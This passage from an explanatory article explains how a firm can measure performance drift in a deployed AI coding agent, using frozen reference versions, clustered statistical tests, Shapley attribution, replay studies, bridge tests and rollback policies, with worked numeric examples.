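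The uncertainty from missing outcomes could easily exceed the four-point system change. Suppose the firm has results for only 900 of its 1,000 live tasks, and 648 of those succeeded. The success rate among known results is 72%, but the rate for all 1,000 tasks could be anywhere from 64.8% to 74.8%.

Ren and Ahn applied their method to a business-analysis agent that their own team runs, using 8,537 turns from 1,136 users. Users were more likely to return within seven days after a failure (79.1%) than otherwise (60.4%), apparently because many came back to try again. A dashboard that counted returns as success would therefore have scored failures higher than other turns. The evaluation also had errors. At first, the AI raters saw only about 6% of the text of long reports, and 90% of the reports seemed free of contradictions. When the raters read 20 of them in full, they found only one without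 contradictions.

They also split the users at random into two halves 4,000 times. The halves had no real difference, so any difference a test found was a false alarm. Tests that treated every turn as independent gave at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because turns from the same user are related. Grouping turns by user and recalibrating the limits reduced this to 4.5%. But the corrected test could reliably detect only rises in the failure rate of at least 3.2 percentage points, which would nearly double the starting rate of 3.6%. The firm in the example should likewise group its tasks by customer, which would probably widen its intervals.

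The two raters in this study agreed well and showed almost no bias relative to each other. But both were Claude models, which may share errors, and Ren and Ahn accept that agreement doesn't establish correctness. They tested their release check on altered logs, not on a real release.

### Whether the projects are comparable

The estimate of performative drift compares different projects, which vary a lot. After adjusting for known characteristics, Russo found that differences between repositories accounted for about 26% of the variation in the underlying propensity of agents' pull requests to be rejected.

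Suppose outcomes within a project are correlated at only 0.1, and each group's 1,000 tasks come from 20 projects with 50 tasks each. The variance is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times as large as for independent tasks, and the standard error of the three-point estimate rises from 1.9 to about 4.5 points. The comparison between the live and frozen systems largely avoids this problem because both systems work on the same projects.

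Projects that have never used an agent also differ systematically from those that have. *Agentic Much?* (2026) found signs of coding agents in 26% of projects up to a year old but 8% of those more than ten years old. A later survey, *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), found that adoption by one measure was four times higher in the newest projects than in older ones. A firm that looks for unexposed projects after launch will therefore tend to find old ones, and many of the rest may have used another company's agent. Keeping a random hold-out group of projects from the start avoids the first problem.

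If that is no longer possible, the firm can compare changes instead of levels. Suppose the March system had scored 82% on the unexposed projects in March. Its score there would have fallen by three points to 79%, while its score on customers' projects fell by four points to 76%. Intrinsic drift would be three points and performative drift one, the reverse of the original split. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) uses this design to compare repositories that adopted agents with matched repositories. The design assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the agent. If each of the four scores comes from 1,000 tasks, the standard error of the performative drift estimate is about 2.6 points.

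Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, compared two histories of the same project, so they didn't need to find comparable projects. They built 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python repositories. Agents did each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier code and once from their own. Across five coding systems and two models, the agents' success rate was 5.6 points lower when they built on their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so run-to-run variation doesn't explain the loss.

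Most of the disadvantage came from old failures rather than untidy code. In 68% of the later tasks, the agent's own earlier code already failed tests from previous tasks. When that code passed all the earlier tests, Pan and colleagues found no clear disadvantage. This suggests that the firm should look for broken behaviour in its repositories before it pays for a general clean-up. But the agents never saw the tests, and their changes stayed in the code even when those changes failed. Reviewers in a real project would reject some of them, so the study may overstate the disadvantage there.

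*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) also found that building on agents' code often has a downside, even after a single earlier change.

### Spillover and systems that don't stay frozen

The frozen system can change the unexposed projects as soon as it works in them, so the firm should run it on copies and discard the results. Developers on those projects can also cause spillover if they learn from colleagues how to write tasks for the agent, as can happen with doctors in hospital hold-out groups.

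Both versions work in the same repositories on customers' projects, so any damage the June version does to them counts as performative drift. The four-point part covers only how well each version handles the next task.

The two versions should not share a memory, because the live agent's notes would then change the frozen one. But a frozen version that keeps only its March notes lacks three months of useful knowledge about each project. If the newer notes help the live agent, its index may stay near 1 even though another update has made the agent worse.

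Outside tools are harder to freeze. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly replayed calls to tools that agents use. One cloud recommendation tool's divergence from its original behaviour rose from 0.10 after one day to the maximum of 1.00 after 55 days. If a tool that both versions call gets worse, both scores fall and the index stays the same. The firm would misread a fault in the deployed system as intrinsic drift.

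### When the order of subtraction matters

The firm measured the effect of the agent's earlier work using the March version, and the effect of changing versions on customers' projects. It never ran the June version on the unexposed projects. If the two effects add, the June version would score 75% there, four points below the March version.

Suppose the June version scores 78% on unexposed projects instead. The update then lowers the score on those projects by only one point, and the accumulated code lowers the June version's score by six points, from 78% to 72%. The same seven points now split into one for the system and six for performative drift, rather than four and three. Both splits are valid, because the June version performs badly on accumulated code and that loss comes from both causes together.

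Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, discuss the same problem in banks' forecasts of loan losses. One solution is the Shapley value, which removes the dependence on order by averaging each cause's contribution over all possible orders. Here it gives 2.5 points to the system change and 4.5 to performative drift. The average hides the three-point interaction, which is the most useful finding, so the firm should report the interaction too. With 1,000 tasks in each of the four groups, the interaction has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

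With k causes, the full calculation needs up to 2ᵏ − 2 extra runs (six for three causes), and every combination of causes must be possible. The firm can't compute a complete average here because it can't observe March repositories containing code that the agent wrote in May.

### Why old logs can't replace a running reference

Running a frozen system costs money, so an operator may want to estimate its score from the live agent's logs. This can work when a model gives a single answer, because the request doesn't depend on the model, but it fails for an agent that takes many steps, because the agent's first action changes the inputs it gets next.

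*The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measures how quickly the log becomes irrelevant. Gonuguntla stopped coding agents partway through a task, rebuilt the environment, and let either the same model or a different one continue. When a different model took over early, its first action differed from the log in 74% to 77% of cases. When the same model continued, it differed in 6% or 35%, depending on the model. After an early switch, only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged steps still matched the agent's actual situation.

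An estimator based on logs also failed to predict any success correctly. It missed all three runs that succeeded and predicted success for two that failed. Five cases are few, and the small models in this experiment solved at most 3% of the tasks by themselves.

Reweighting the log is impractical here, although hospitals can do it with treatment decisions. The weight for a whole task is the product of the probability ratios for all its steps. A 50-step task with a ratio of 1.1 at every step would have a weight of about 117, so a few such tasks would dominate the estimate. The log also lacks data on actions that the live system almost never takes.

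The firm can instead save a copy of each repository as it was when the task arrived and run the frozen system on the copy. Gonuguntla rebuilt environments this way, and 99.99% of the repeated commands returned the same status code as before. But the copy can't recreate how a customer would have answered the frozen system's questions.

### Costs and retired models

Running a frozen reference on live traffic gives some users an older system. In the example this helps them, because the March version is better. If the June version had improved to 84%, sending 1,000 tasks to the frozen March version would produce about 80 fewer successes than sending them to the June version. Judging also costs money. Yitao Li's monitor costs about 64% as much as having an expensive judge score every output, or 21% in a less sensitive version.

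*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) reduces costs by running part of a fixed benchmark and estimating the full score. The paper tests how accurately this method recovers scores and rankings, but not whether the method detects a decline in time to stop a release.

The reference may also become unavailable when a provider retires its model. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a bridge test, which compares the old and new references directly before the switch. The firm could make its June version, which scored 0.95 relative to the March version, the next reference. If its September version then scores 0.98 relative to the June one, its score relative to the March one is about 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93. This assumes that the June version would still score 0.95 relative to the March one in September's environment.

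Errors and tolerated losses accumulate with each replacement. If the firm lets each new reference be up to two points worse than the last, a fall of eight points could go unnoticed after four replacements. Lonkar derives a limit on this cumulative loss, but supports the method only with theory and a simulation. A firm that can store and run the model's weights itself avoids most replacements.

### When alarms change the agent

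A monitor becomes part of a second feedback loop if its alarms lead to changes in the agent. Suppose an unchanged agent succeeds 76% of the time on 250 tasks a week, and the firm rolls back to an earlier version whenever a weekly score falls below 72%. Chance alone will trigger about three rollbacks a year. The score will usually rise the week after each one, even if the rollback made no difference, so the firm may conclude that its alarms work.

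Frequent checks with an ordinary significance test raise the chance of a false alarm. Yitao Li found that repeating such a test at the 5% level after every new observation gave a false alarm in 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method keeps the overall false-alarm rate below a chosen limit however often the operator checks.

The right response also depends on what changed. Barboza and colleagues classify drift by where it occurs in the causal chain. For the coding agent, the mix of tasks could change (exogenous drift), or customers could describe the same kinds of task more briefly (endogenous drift). Reviewers could apply different rules to the same work (target drift). Tighter deadlines could make both task descriptions and reviews hastier (confounder drift), or a new security scan could start to affect which changes pass (structural drift). Identifying the type of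 drift doesn't establish whether the agent caused it. Customers might write shorter descriptions because of a company policy or because they now trust the agent, and only a comparison with unexposed projects could help tell which.

In simulations, Barboza and colleagues tested a classifier that kept learning from new data, with and without a detector that reset it after an alarm. Resets can help when old knowledge contradicts the new situation, but in some of the more complex simulations they seemed to reduce accuracy more than continued learning did.

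*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) therefore separates alerting the operator from changing the system. If a detector signals drift but there are too few labelled outcomes to retrain safely, or performance hasn't fallen far enough, the operator gets an alert and the model stays as it is. Retraining follows if enough labels arrive while the signal persists.

Tuning the agent on the monitoring results also makes the monitor part of the feedback loop. If engineers revise prompts until the score on a fixed sample recovers, that sample no longer measures quality independently. Lonkar would require new tasks for each revised version. The firm should also log every alarm and its response, because data from before and after a rollback come from different systems. When an alarm is not urgent, the firm could roll back a random half of the projects first and measure whether the rollback helps.
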